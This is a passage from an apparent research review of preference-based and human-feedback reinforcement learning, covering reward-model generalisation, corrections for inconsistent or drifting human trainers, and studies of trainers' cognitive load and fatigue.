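McKinney and colleagues looked at the clips used to learn these rewards. An agent that practises a lot between questions soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running. The reward model is then trained on few examples of the stages between flailing and running, which a new agent has to pass through. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and the effect of longer practice did not clearly appear in their smaller grid tasks.

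The learned reward failed in a different way in one of those tasks, where an agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents mostly stayed in that room, so the comparisons contained little about the other one, and a single reward model sometimes predicted very high rewards in places the comparisons didn't cover. Some new agents went to those places and earned almost no true reward. With an ensemble of five models, whose errors partly averaged out, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with either design, so testing only them would not have revealed the problem.

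A program gave all the answers in this study and the tasks were simple, so the failure rates may not hold for human trainers. An hour of comparisons can produce a good policy without producing a reward function that works for other agents, though this may not matter to someone who only needs the original agent.

### Leaving out the reward model

Some methods use the answers to change the policy directly. If preferences express regret, each answer depends on the advantages of the actions in the two clips. In a common form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for varying its actions, the advantage of an action under the best policy is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that policy gives the action. The policy's probabilities can therefore replace predicted rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula.

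For example, suppose each clip has two actions. The current policy gives the actions in clip 1 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip 2 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so the products are 0.2 and 0.05. With a proportionality constant of 1, the predicted chance that the trainer prefers clip 1 is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. If the trainer prefers clip 2, training makes the actions in clip 2 more likely and those in clip 1 less likely.

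Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) works this way, but it treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it. If a clumsy policy moves the arm to a good position and then fumbles, CPL may learn that the position was bad. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (PPL) records which policy produced each clip and calculates regret assuming that this policy would have carried on. The researchers compared both methods with P-IQL, which does learn a reward model, on six Meta-World tasks. The table gives success rates after training on clips from policies of mixed skill, with one comparison per clip.

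| Task | P-IQL (with reward model) | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 71% | 51% | 84% |
| Bin Picking | 48% | 18% | 84% |
| Drawer Open | 48% | 32% | 61% |
| Plate Slide | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| Sweep Into | 64% | 56% | 63% |
| Door Open | 44% | 19% | 34% |

PPL did much better than P-IQL on three tasks, about the same on two and worse on Door Open, with about 6% as many parameters. However, the preferences came from a program that chose the clip with less regret. This favors PPL, which models people as choosing by regret, over P-IQL, which models them as comparing total rewards.

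Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) also use the policy's probabilities to predict preferences in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learned faster than agents with a reward model in a small grid where 40% of moves went in the opposite direction. Each answer in the main comparison was the majority vote of 500 simulated annotators, but Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern with smaller groups.

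SP3O also has no reward model, but it needs an estimate of how strongly people prefer one clip to the other. It sends each pair to several evaluators and converts the share of votes into a difference in value. If eight out of ten evaluators prefer clip 1, the estimated difference is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4. With ten evaluators, each pair requires ten human judgements, whereas Christiano and colleagues' method can learn from one judgement per pair.

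## How consistent trainers are, and how algorithms correct for it

Suppose a trainer scores a clip 8 out of 10 and later scores an identical clip 5. The trainer may have made a mistake on one of them, or may have become stricter. If the scores came from two people, one may be more generous than the other, or they may want the robot to do different things. The agent receives an 8 and a 5 in every case, but each explanation calls for a different correction.

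### The same hundred clips, twice

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured how often trainers contradict themselves. Ninety workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged a humanoid robot as it tried to press a button. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one small movement of the arm. Half the workers clicked "good" or "bad" after every clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice.

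The robot did exactly the same thing both times, so any change in a worker's answers came from the worker. The last column of the table shows the agreement expected from random answers.

| Type of answer | Agreement between first and second viewing | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

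Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad labels if mismatches of up to two points don't count. That allowance is generous, since it treats a 5 and a 7 as the same answer, but the scores are still far more consistent than chance.

The figure for labels also gives a rough error rate. Suppose each worker has a fixed opinion of every clip and clicks the wrong button with probability *e*, independently each time. The two labels match if both are right or both are wrong:

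(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.763, which gives *e* ≈ 0.14

This is well above the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, which means only 5% wrong answers because half of random answers are right by chance. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people comparing clips were wrong 12% to 37% of the time.

Many workers also became more generous or stricter overall. In Yu and colleagues' study, 74 of 90 workers changed their average score by more than 0.5 points between the halves, or their share of "good" labels by more than 5 percentage points. Of these, 48 became more generous. Noise explains part of this, because a worker who changes 24 labels out of 100 at random has about a 30% chance of passing the 5-percentage-point limit. Under a stricter statistical test, the change was significant for 15 of the 45 workers who gave labels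 and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. In MacGlashan and colleagues' study, trainers judged the same step by a virtual dog differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Yu and colleagues' robot was no better in the second half than in the first, so improvement can't explain the shift in the workers' judgments.

Workers were even less consistent with each other than with themselves. On average, a worker's labels differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the group, and a worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84%. The test compared each person's overall mix of high and low answers, so two people could differ significantly because one was more generous, even if they ranked the clips identically.

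Scoring took only slightly longer than labelling, averaging 29 minutes 56 seconds against 29 minutes 22 seconds. Yu and colleagues also checked how closely the answers matched what three algorithms are designed to treat them as: an action's long-term value relative to the alternatives (TAMER), its rank among them (policy shaping) and its advantage (COACH). They found no significant difference between labels and scores for any of the three.

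### Sorting each trainer's scores

A 6 may be praise from a strict trainer and criticism from a generous one. Yu and colleagues' correction, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), uses each trainer's own scores to decide which ones count as positive:

1. It waits for the first 20 scores, then puts those above their average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps the arrangement that puts the groups further apart.
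3. It gives the score a weight, called its confidence, that depends on where it falls within its group.
4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group. This reduces the overlap.

The second step uses the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the other. In the example below, it equals the difference between the groups' averages. Both trainers have just given a 6.

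| | Strict trainer | Generous trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive group so far | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Negative group so far | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Distance if the 6 is positive | 7.5 − 3 = 4.5 | 8.25 − 6 = 2.25 |
| Distance if the 6 is negative | 8 − 3.75 = 4.25 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| STEADY's label for the 6 | positive | negative |

The weight in the third step is

confidence = 1 ± *p* + *q*

where *p* is the share of the group's distribution that lies between the two groups' averages, and *q* is the share between the group's own average and the new score. The sign is plus if the score lies on the side away from the other group and minus if it lies on the side towards it. With two well-separated, bell-shaped groups, *p* is about 0.5. A positive score one standard deviation above its group's average then reaches the agent as 1 + 0.5 + 0.34 = 1.84, and one the same distance below as 1 − 0.5 + 0.34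 = 0.84. The published formula has an odd feature. On the side towards the other group, a score gains weight as it moves closer to that group, where one would expect less confidence.

To test the correction, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's answers and ran it ten times on the real robot. The total reward for a run could range from −50 to 14.

| Feedback | Average reward compared with STEADY |
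|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels | 4.22 lower |
| Scores, positive if above 5 | 4.99 lower |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Scores, positive if above the average of the latest 20 | 6.07 lower |

Corrected scores beat plain labels by about 7% of the possible range. Uncorrected scores did slightly worse than labels, so the finer scale helped only after the correction. The method in the last row did worst, although it is the best suited to following a trainer whose standards change. It may have failed because it labels much of every stretch as bad, even when the arm does everything right.

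This evidence comes from one easy task, with a single repetition in a session of about half an hour. The workers' answers also had no effect on the robot they were watching. STEADY keeps old scores in its groups, so it would probably adjust slowly to a trainer who became stricter halfway through.

Another way to get more consistent answers is to ask a different question. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) had 18 people score a robot's tea-making from 0 to 100, while 18 others estimated what percentage of the task it had completed. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start but still went through the remaining motions. By the end, the average score was 91 and the average progress estimate was 23. The scores varied more between people, with a standard deviation of 28.3 against 15.6 for the estimates. The estimates also varied less in the three other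 flawed recordings, though only one of those differences was statistically significant. However, progress estimates convey little about quality. When the robot let the cup fall onto the table instead of placing it, the final score was 63, compared with 95 for a perfect run, but the progress estimates for the two runs were almost the same.

### Comparing only scores from the same few seconds

Trainers who watch an agent learn have more reason to change their standards than people who judge a recording. *Pref-GUIDE* analysed live scores between −1 and 1 from 50 people who had trained agents for an earlier method, GUIDE. Each person had spent five minutes on a bowling game and ten minutes each on a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. For one trainer, the researchers took eight short segments from each game and matched each with the most similar segment at least 100 time steps away. The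 paired segments looked nearly identical but had very different scores.

The paper attributes this pattern to people first rewarding an agent for exploring and later expecting it to head for the goal. Noise could also produce the pattern, and so could a perfectly consistent trainer. In a treasure hunt, for example, a consistent trainer could approve of the agent walking into an empty corner the first time but not the second, when it wastes time, even though the three-image segments of the two visits may look the same.

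The correction assumes that a trainer's standard stays roughly constant for a few seconds. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons, one for every pair. The segment with the higher score counts as preferred, but scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. The ten-score window then moves forward by one score. A reward model learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as if the trainer had compared the segments directly.

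Suppose a trainer scores three consecutive segments 0.2, 0.25 and 0.6. The first two tie, and the third beats both. Later the trainer is stricter and scores three similar segments −0.3, −0.25 and 0.1. The comparisons are the same, but a model that predicts the scores themselves would have to fit both 0.2 and −0.3 for similar behaviour. The drawback is that the reward model never receives direct comparisons between early and late behaviour.

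This version, Pref-GUIDE Individual, trains one reward model per person. In a second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, all 50 reward models judge each pair, and the average of their votes becomes the label. If 35 models favour the first segment, 5 call a tie and 10 favour the second, the label is (35 + 2.5) ÷ 50 = 0.75. A final reward model learns from these labels, which reflect how divided the votes were.

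The researchers then let the agents continue training on the learned rewards without a person, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the other games. They reported results for all 50 trainers and for the 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests. With the top 15, the individual version beat GUIDE, which predicts the raw scores, in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, so comparing nearby scores did not make up for poor feedback. The voting version did best in both groups. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat agents trained with a detailed reward written by experts.

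Part of that advantage could come simply from having 50 people's data, so the researchers also trained a single reward model on everyone's comparisons together. This model did well in bowling but worse than voting in the two harder games, where different trainers' labels for similar behaviour conflicted. A plain majority vote, which ignores how close the vote was, also did worse than the averaged labels.

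### Simulated trainers and their flaws

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of simulated trainers for experiments on unreliable feedback. Each is a program that compares clips using the task's true reward and has at most one flaw. Later methods for learning from noisy comparisons, such as *RIME* (2024), use the same programs.

| Simulated trainer | How it answers |
|---|---|
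| Oracle | Picks the clip with more reward |
| Mistake | Gives the opposite of Oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close calls |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, by a factor of 0.9 per step |
| Skip | Doesn't answer if both clips contain too little reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |

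The myopic trainer gives the last step of a clip ten times as much weight as one 22 steps earlier.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the trainers that give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues also tried treating every answer as slightly uncertain, which is related to Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, but it did not help. On the four-legged robot, agents learned more from Skip and Equal than from Oracle's perfect answers, which suggests that forcing a choice between two almost equal clips may do more harm than good.

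These programs' mistakes are easier to correct than people's. If three Mistake trainers judge every pair and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge every pair of clips of a two-legged robot, used the majority's answer and compared the results with those of an Oracle program. In the table, 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

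| Task | After the first round: people | After the first round: program | After the last round: people | After the last round: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People trained the robot better at first, when it mostly flailed. Metcalf and colleagues think this was because people called ties, which the program never did. After the last round, agents taught by the program were ahead on all three tasks. A majority vote among 50 people removes nearly all independent mistakes, so people probably fell behind because of judgements that many of them shared. For example, the robot they taught to walk ended up running, with both feet off the ground at times.

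Agreement between the people rose during training from about 0.1 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agents still ended up behind. Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help either. After the first round, agents trained on the 100 such pairs scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for agents trained on 100 random pairs. The two groups scored about the same on running.

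B-Pref's simulated trainers also never change their standards, get tired or disagree about the goal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each simulated flaw on its own may not match real behaviour. Results can change when real answers replace the simulated ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods that choose which clips to ask about. With labels from a real crowd, none did better by choosing clips than by asking about random ones, and none predicted the crowd's answers well. The paper suggests that people in the crowd may have had different preferences.

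### Matching the correction to the cause

Anyone collecting judgements can find out why they conflict by showing some clips to the same person twice and to several different people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend such checks for language models in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), along with rewording questions, changing the order of the options and recording who gave each answer.

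| Cause | What repeated clips reveal | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One person's answers change in both directions | Combine several answers and give reliable people more weight |
| Drift | One person's later scores are mostly higher, or mostly lower | Compare only scores from the same short period |
| Different use of the scale | Two people give different scores but rank the clips alike | Rescale each person's scores, or use only their order |
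| Different goals | Two people are each consistent but rank the clips differently | Learn a separate reward function for each group |

People's preferences are least consistent when they see little difference between the options. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers from a language model, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer 74% of the time when they had first found it much better, and 59% of the time when they had found it slightly better. The paper then used only the strong preferences to test its models. Removing inconsistent people is riskier, because those who remain may hold different views from those removed. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters from one set of harmful-content ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the items.

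An alternative to STEADY for people who use the scale differently is to use only the order of their ratings. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* chose their own number of rating levels, and used between 4 and 12. The paper's method, R4, takes one trajectory from each of a person's levels and trains the reward model to rank them in the same order as the person did. On both robot tasks, agents trained with R4 learned faster and did better than those trained with an older method that assigns each level a fixed band of reward. R4 can also add or merge levels during training, which gives it some protection against drift.

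Inconsistency is hardest to correct when trainers have different goals, because combining their answers removes the minority's wishes along with the noise. Pref-GUIDE's voting works well when every trainer wants the agent to find the treasure. If a third of them wanted it to stay out of sight instead, the averaged labels would mostly reflect what the majority wanted.

Chhan and colleagues try to distinguish careless trainers from trainers with another goal by how often they agree with each other. Suppose two careful trainers are right 90% of the time and a careless one 60%. If they err independently, the two careful trainers agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, but each agrees with the careless one on only 58%. The algorithm can therefore estimate each trainer's reliability without knowing any correct answers, and weight their votes by it. In simulated crowds of 7 to 15 trainers,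 the weighted vote beat a majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by less than 4 percentage points.

A trainer with a different goal disagrees with the majority more systematically than a careless one. In one test, 11 simulated trainers wanted a one-legged robot to move forward fast and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the trainers' weights fell into two clear groups. Once the robot had learned to do both at once, clips that were better by one standard were usually better by the other, and the weights no longer separated the groups. With 150 trainers, the algorithm could again sort them early in training and recover each group's preferences with an error of about 1% or less. Chhan and colleagues have not yet tested this with people. The method also requires every trainer to answer every query, so 15 trainers give 15 times as many answers as one.

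## How mentally demanding each kind of judgement is

Choosing the best part of a recording may be far more tiring than clicking a thumbs-up, and counting a crowd's answers doesn't capture that difference. Psychologists call this mental effort cognitive load, the share of a person's limited working memory that a task takes up. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from people's ratings of their own effort, their reactions to a second task, or the time they take.

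### How researchers measure cognitive load

The Paas scale is a single question about how much mental effort a task demanded, with nine possible answers. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA created for the aviation industry, has six parts. According to *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, three parts concern the demands of the task (mental demand, physical demand and time pressure) and three how the person coped (performance, effort and frustration). The raw score is the average of the six ratings. In the weighted version, people also say how much each part contributed to their workload.

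Averaging six ratings can obscure which of them account for a difference. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare simulated clips of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. They compared these people's ratings with those of 12 others, from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand.

| Part of the NASA-TLX | Comparing clips | Moving the arm by hand |
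|---|---|---|
| All six parts | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| The other five parts | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Comparing clips looks easier overall, but about two thirds of the gap comes from the physical work of moving the arm. Neither the overall gap nor the gap that remains without the physical work was statistically significant. Groups of 12 are too small to detect anything but a large difference, so comparing clips could still be somewhat less mentally demanding, or somewhat more.

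People also give these ratings from memory. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* reports that a single rating at the end of a series of tasks can differ from the average of ratings given after each task. In one of its experiments, this difference appeared with complex tasks but not with simple ones. The paper recommends asking for a rating after every task, but this would interrupt a trainer who answers hundreds of queries.

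A second task can measure mental load while the trainer is still judging. For example, the trainer might have to press a key whenever a shape changes colour. If judging takes up most of the trainer's working memory, less is left for watching the shape, and the trainer responds more slowly. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* also describes the reverse design, in which researchers measure how much the second task worsens performance on the main one.

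*A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) counts continuous measurement as the method's advantage over ratings. However, researchers have no standard second task, so results are hard to compare between studies. The second task also disturbs the main one and adds its own load, as *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* points out. Someone with a large working memory may cope with both tasks so easily that a difference in load barely shows.

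Time per answer is the easiest measure to collect because a program can record it without questioning the trainer. But it includes the time spent watching, and slow answers are not always demanding. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. The participants took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average to describe their wishes freely in speech or text and 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in a questionnaire, but they rated the free description as less mentally demanding. For the same reason, the nearly equal times that Yu and colleagues found for good-or-bad labels and 0-to-10 scores don't show that the two are equally demanding.

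### Four ways to teach, compared

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, used all three kinds of measure to compare four ways of teaching an agent. They first described each way by four features. For a trajectory of *T* steps and an agent with *k* possible actions, the features have these values:

| What the trainer does | Steps to look at | Size of the response | Ways to choose which steps to respond to | Possible responses |
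|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | 0 | *T* | 0 | *k*ᵀ |
| Gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | *T* | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks the better of two trajectories | 2*T* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Marks the good or bad parts | *T* | 0 to *T* | 2ᵀ | 2ᵀ |

The zeros in the fourth column mean that the trainer has to respond to the whole trajectory or supply all of it. A comparison counts as a response of size 2 because the trainer puts two trajectories in order. The trainer can mark or not mark each of the T steps, which gives 2ᵀ possible patterns of marks. A trajectory of 10 steps allows 1,024 patterns, and an agent with four actions allows 4¹⁰, or about a million, different demonstrations of that length.

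Koppol and colleagues expected cognitive load to rise with the size of the teacher's response and the number of possible responses. On that view, demonstrations would be among the most demanding ways to teach, and a thumbs-up would be the least demanding.

The study recruited 150 people online and kept the results of 144. Half of them taught with a lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land upright between two flags. The other half worked with picture captions. Each participant used all four ways of teaching, in varying order, and answered five questions with each.

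In the lander task, participants steered the craft with four keyboard controls, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a video of a landing, picked the better of two videos, or used a two-ended slider to select the best part of one video. In the picture task, they typed a one-word caption, judged a caption, picked the better of two captions, or marked the parts of the picture that best justified a caption. Throughout, they had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. After each set of five questions, they rated their mental effort on the Paas scale.

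The table shows the main results. Apart from the last row, it lists only statistically significant differences.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Selecting a part highest; comparisons higher than thumbs | Selecting a part highest |
| Time per answer | Selecting a part longest; comparisons longer than thumbs or demonstrations | Selecting a part longest |
| Reaction to the pink circle | Slower during demonstrations than thumbs | Fastest while selecting a part |
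| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrations and thumbs than for the other two | Highest for demonstrations, then thumbs |
| Order of preference | Demonstration, comparison, thumbs, selecting a part | Thumbs, comparison, demonstration, selecting a part |

Selecting the best part did worst on nearly every measure. In both tasks, participants found it the most frustrating, the most needlessly complex and the hardest to use. In the lander task, participants preferred making comparisons to giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even though they rated comparisons as harder, so people don't simply choose whatever takes the least effort.

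The number of possible responses does not explain well why selecting was so hard. The slider could only mark one unbroken stretch, and a trajectory of 10 steps has 55 of those, not 1,024. A demonstration of the same length has about a million possible forms, yet people did not rate it as harder. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people steering a lander don't think about all the possible flights, only about what to do next. Someone selecting the best part of a video has to decide where it starts and ends, and neither point may be obvious.

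### Whether demonstrating is harder than judging

Participants in Koppol and colleagues' study rated selecting a part as harder than demonstrating, and they did not rate any kind of judgement as significantly easier than demonstrating in either task. These ratings did not support the assumption, often made by researchers, that judging an agent takes less effort than showing it what to do. Knox and Stone, for example, speculated that giving feedback "places less cognitive load on the trainer" than demonstrating does (quoted in Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*).

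The reaction times do not match the difficulty ratings. In the lander task, people noticed the pink circle more slowly while demonstrating than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which would normally indicate a higher load. In the picture task, they reacted fastest during the selection task that they had rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues cite earlier research with the same kind of mismatch, and suggest that people took longer over demanding questions and so had more opportunities to respond to the circle.

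Reaction times to the circle may also have partly reflected how free people's eyes and hands were. A participant thinking about a still picture can glance at the circle without missing anything, but one landing a spacecraft has to keep watching the craft and already has fingers on the keys, so slow reactions during a demonstration would not necessarily mean that demonstrating took more thought.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) offers some support for the common assumption. People either played a game as a demonstration or passively watched an agent play, and their average NASA-TLX scores were higher when they played. However, the watchers didn't have to judge anything, because the researchers tried to read their opinion of the agent from blood-flow signals in the brain. The study therefore compared demonstrating with only watching, whereas some trainers also have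 to choose a score or find a mistake.

The difficulty of a demonstration must also depend on the controls. The lunar lander needs only four keys, and most people can easily type a one-word caption. Koppol and colleagues estimated performance from people's speed and confidence, not from whether they landed safely, so a quick crash could count as an easy demonstration. Their result shows that demonstrating can be as easy as judging in simple tasks, but it doesn't settle the question for tasks that the trainer can't perform.

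### What five questions can't show

Koppol and colleagues made the lander videos by hand and did not train an agent on the answers, so their study shows how much effort each kind of answer takes but not how much an agent would learn from it. In the 10-step example, choosing one of 55 stretches can convey almost six times as much information as choosing one of two answers. If people choose well, selecting a stretch could be worth the extra effort.

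Five questions are also too few to make anyone tired. Shankar and colleagues had their ten participants compare many more pairs. Each pair showed two ways a robot could behave in a kitchen, which differed in its speed, its distance from the user or how often it notified the user. The full set had 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then, participants had made an average of 41 comparisons, or one every 44 seconds. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

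Participants rated the comparisons as more of a burden than free description on all six parts of the NASA-TLX. One person gave the free description straight after the comparisons and was still so tired that their effort and frustration ratings for it rose too. Task order can therefore distort such ratings, especially in a small study. Shankar and colleagues varied the order between participants, but there were only ten, so one tired participant was enough to change which method had the lower average for effort and frustration.

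These comparisons took about ten times as long as those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The participants, the videos and the ways of answering all differed, so we can infer little from the difference about comparing itself. Even for the same person and task, the mental load can change with the question. In Merker and colleagues' study, participants reported a lower workload when the robot told them which feature to look at, such as its distance from a laptop.

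### Giving feedback while doing another job

A trainer who works alongside a robot may have to judge it while doing a job. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers have evaluated such systems. They screened 199 publications from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Eight studies counted how much feedback people gave, and five measured cognitive load, typically with the NASA-TLX. Only one measured trust, and one measured how safe people felt.

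Coroiu and colleagues then ran an experiment in virtual reality. Participants stood at a workstation and sorted the contents of crates by colour, while a humanoid robot brought new crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt. Participants also had to judge, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the robot kept enough distance from the people and robots around it. Some could open the feedback window whenever they wanted. For the others, it opened automatically after every three crates the robot took to the belt. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

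| | Feedback on request | Feedback at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average number of judgements | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

Four other people gave no feedback at all, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

The two groups' NASA-TLX scores did not clearly differ (estimated difference −0.15 on a normalised scale, 95% interval −0.78 to 0.48). The time people spent on each judgement did not clearly differ either. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that prompting people produces more feedback "without additional human effort".

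The data don't support such a firm conclusion. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the loads were equal, and this one is wide. Its width is about what one would expect with groups of this size if the scale is in standard deviations. The experiment can't rule out a difference of 0.78 standard deviations, which would mean that the average member of one group felt a higher mental load than about 78% of the other group.

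The questionnaire also covered the whole session, in which people spent most of their time sorting crates. Four extra clicks in up to 15 minutes would hardly change the total, even if each click was a nuisance. The prompted group gave 76% more judgements, so if each took the same time, it spent about 76% more time on feedback.

The unprompted judgements were more informative about how safe people felt, which participants rated in a questionnaire after the session. The researchers estimated that each additional unit of perceived safety multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 in the unprompted group, compared with 1.07 in the prompted group, where people who had felt safer were hardly more likely to have given one. The interval around this difference is again wide, but it excludes zero.

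Timing may explain why. A person who could open the window at any moment could respond just after the robot came too close. The prompt appeared just after a delivery, which may have encouraged approval, and any discomfort might have passed by then. Coroiu and colleagues add that the question's wording may have discouraged criticism. The robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was technically "sufficient" even when people disliked it.

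The robot also did not learn during the session. It followed a game engine's fixed navigation program, and the participants' judgements had no effect on it. In real training, people would see the robot improve or fail to respond to their judgements. Either could change how tiring they find the training and how much feedback they give, as happened in the cake-baking study.

### How long people keep training

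How demanding a single judgement is matters less if the trainer soon stops giving feedback. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, several studies have found that people give less feedback over time and that less of it is positive. The survey treats the drop in positive feedback as a loss of quality due to fatigue, but it could also be explained by trainers raising their standards.

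People who are asked questions frequently can keep answering after they have stopped thinking about the answers, so a count of answers would not reveal the problem. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which people who faced a stream of questions from a learning agent became frustrated and bored. Some reported that they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching.

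Bignold and colleagues' own experiment compared judging with advising. Twenty students without experience of machine learning trained an agent in Mountain Car. Ten judged the agent's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten told it to go left or right next. They had half a second to respond at each step, though they could lengthen or shorten this a little. The session ended when they thought the agent had learned the task or when they got tired of training it.

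The advisers responded at more than twice as many steps as the judges, and their input was about twice as accurate. Two thirds of the judgements were positive. Afterwards, most people in both groups said they were content with the time they had spent.

The set-up favoured the advisers, so these results may not show that advising is less tiring. All participants learned the best solution beforehand, so advisers didn't have to work out the right action. Late advice also did less harm than a late judgement. If the car should keep accelerating left, the advice "left" is still correct one step later, but a late "wrong" may be applied to a different action that was right. The judges' lower accuracy could therefore come from the half-second limit rather than the difficulty of judging.

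The sample was also small in that participants trained for only one episode and responded at about nine steps on average. Bignold and colleagues counted differences as statistically significant up to a *p*-value of 0.1146, exactly the *p*-value of one of their own results, instead of the usual 0.05. The differences in accuracy and in the number of steps are also significant at 0.05, but the difference in the share of steps with a response is not. The length of a session doesn't show how demanding it was, since people could stop either because they were satisfied or because they were tired.

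Li and colleagues gave their 51 trainers much more freedom, letting them teach a TAMER agent to play Tetris over the internet as often as they liked for seven days. One group used the ordinary game screen. A second group also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. A third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, calculated from how much the situation differed from those in which it had already received feedback.

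| Extra information | Participants | Training time | Pieces placed | Feedback given | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | – | 926.5 |
| Agent's performance | 16 | +220% | +565% | +165% | 1,241.8 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 19 | +128% | +274% | +390% | 645.1 |

The percentages are increases over the group without extra information. Everyone in that group had stopped training by the time their agent had placed about 3,000 pieces, whereas the longest training in the study lasted about 20,000 pieces.

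Both charts seem to have kept people training for longer, although the judging was no easier. So people may stop because they can't see progress, not only because they are tired. Some of the statistical evidence is weak, because Li and colleagues tested only for increases, which makes significance easier to reach. With ordinary two-sided tests, neither the extra training time in the uncertainty group nor the extra feedback in the performance group would be significant at the usual level.

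More effort did not reliably produce better agents. People who saw the agent's uncertainty gave the most feedback, but their agents had the lowest average score. Li and colleagues suspect that these trainers were trying to shrink the uncertainty bars instead of improving the agent's play, and found that much of the feedback concerned situations probably of little use for learning. People who saw the agent's performance gave less feedback per piece than those with the ordinary screen, and their agents scored highest. None of the differences in final score was statistically significant, so the order of the groups may be due to chance.

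Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the agent chose moves it rated as worse whenever its trainer had given little feedback recently. The trainers responded by giving feedback more often, but their agents played worse than ordinary TAMER agents.

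## How the burden grows with states, actions and length

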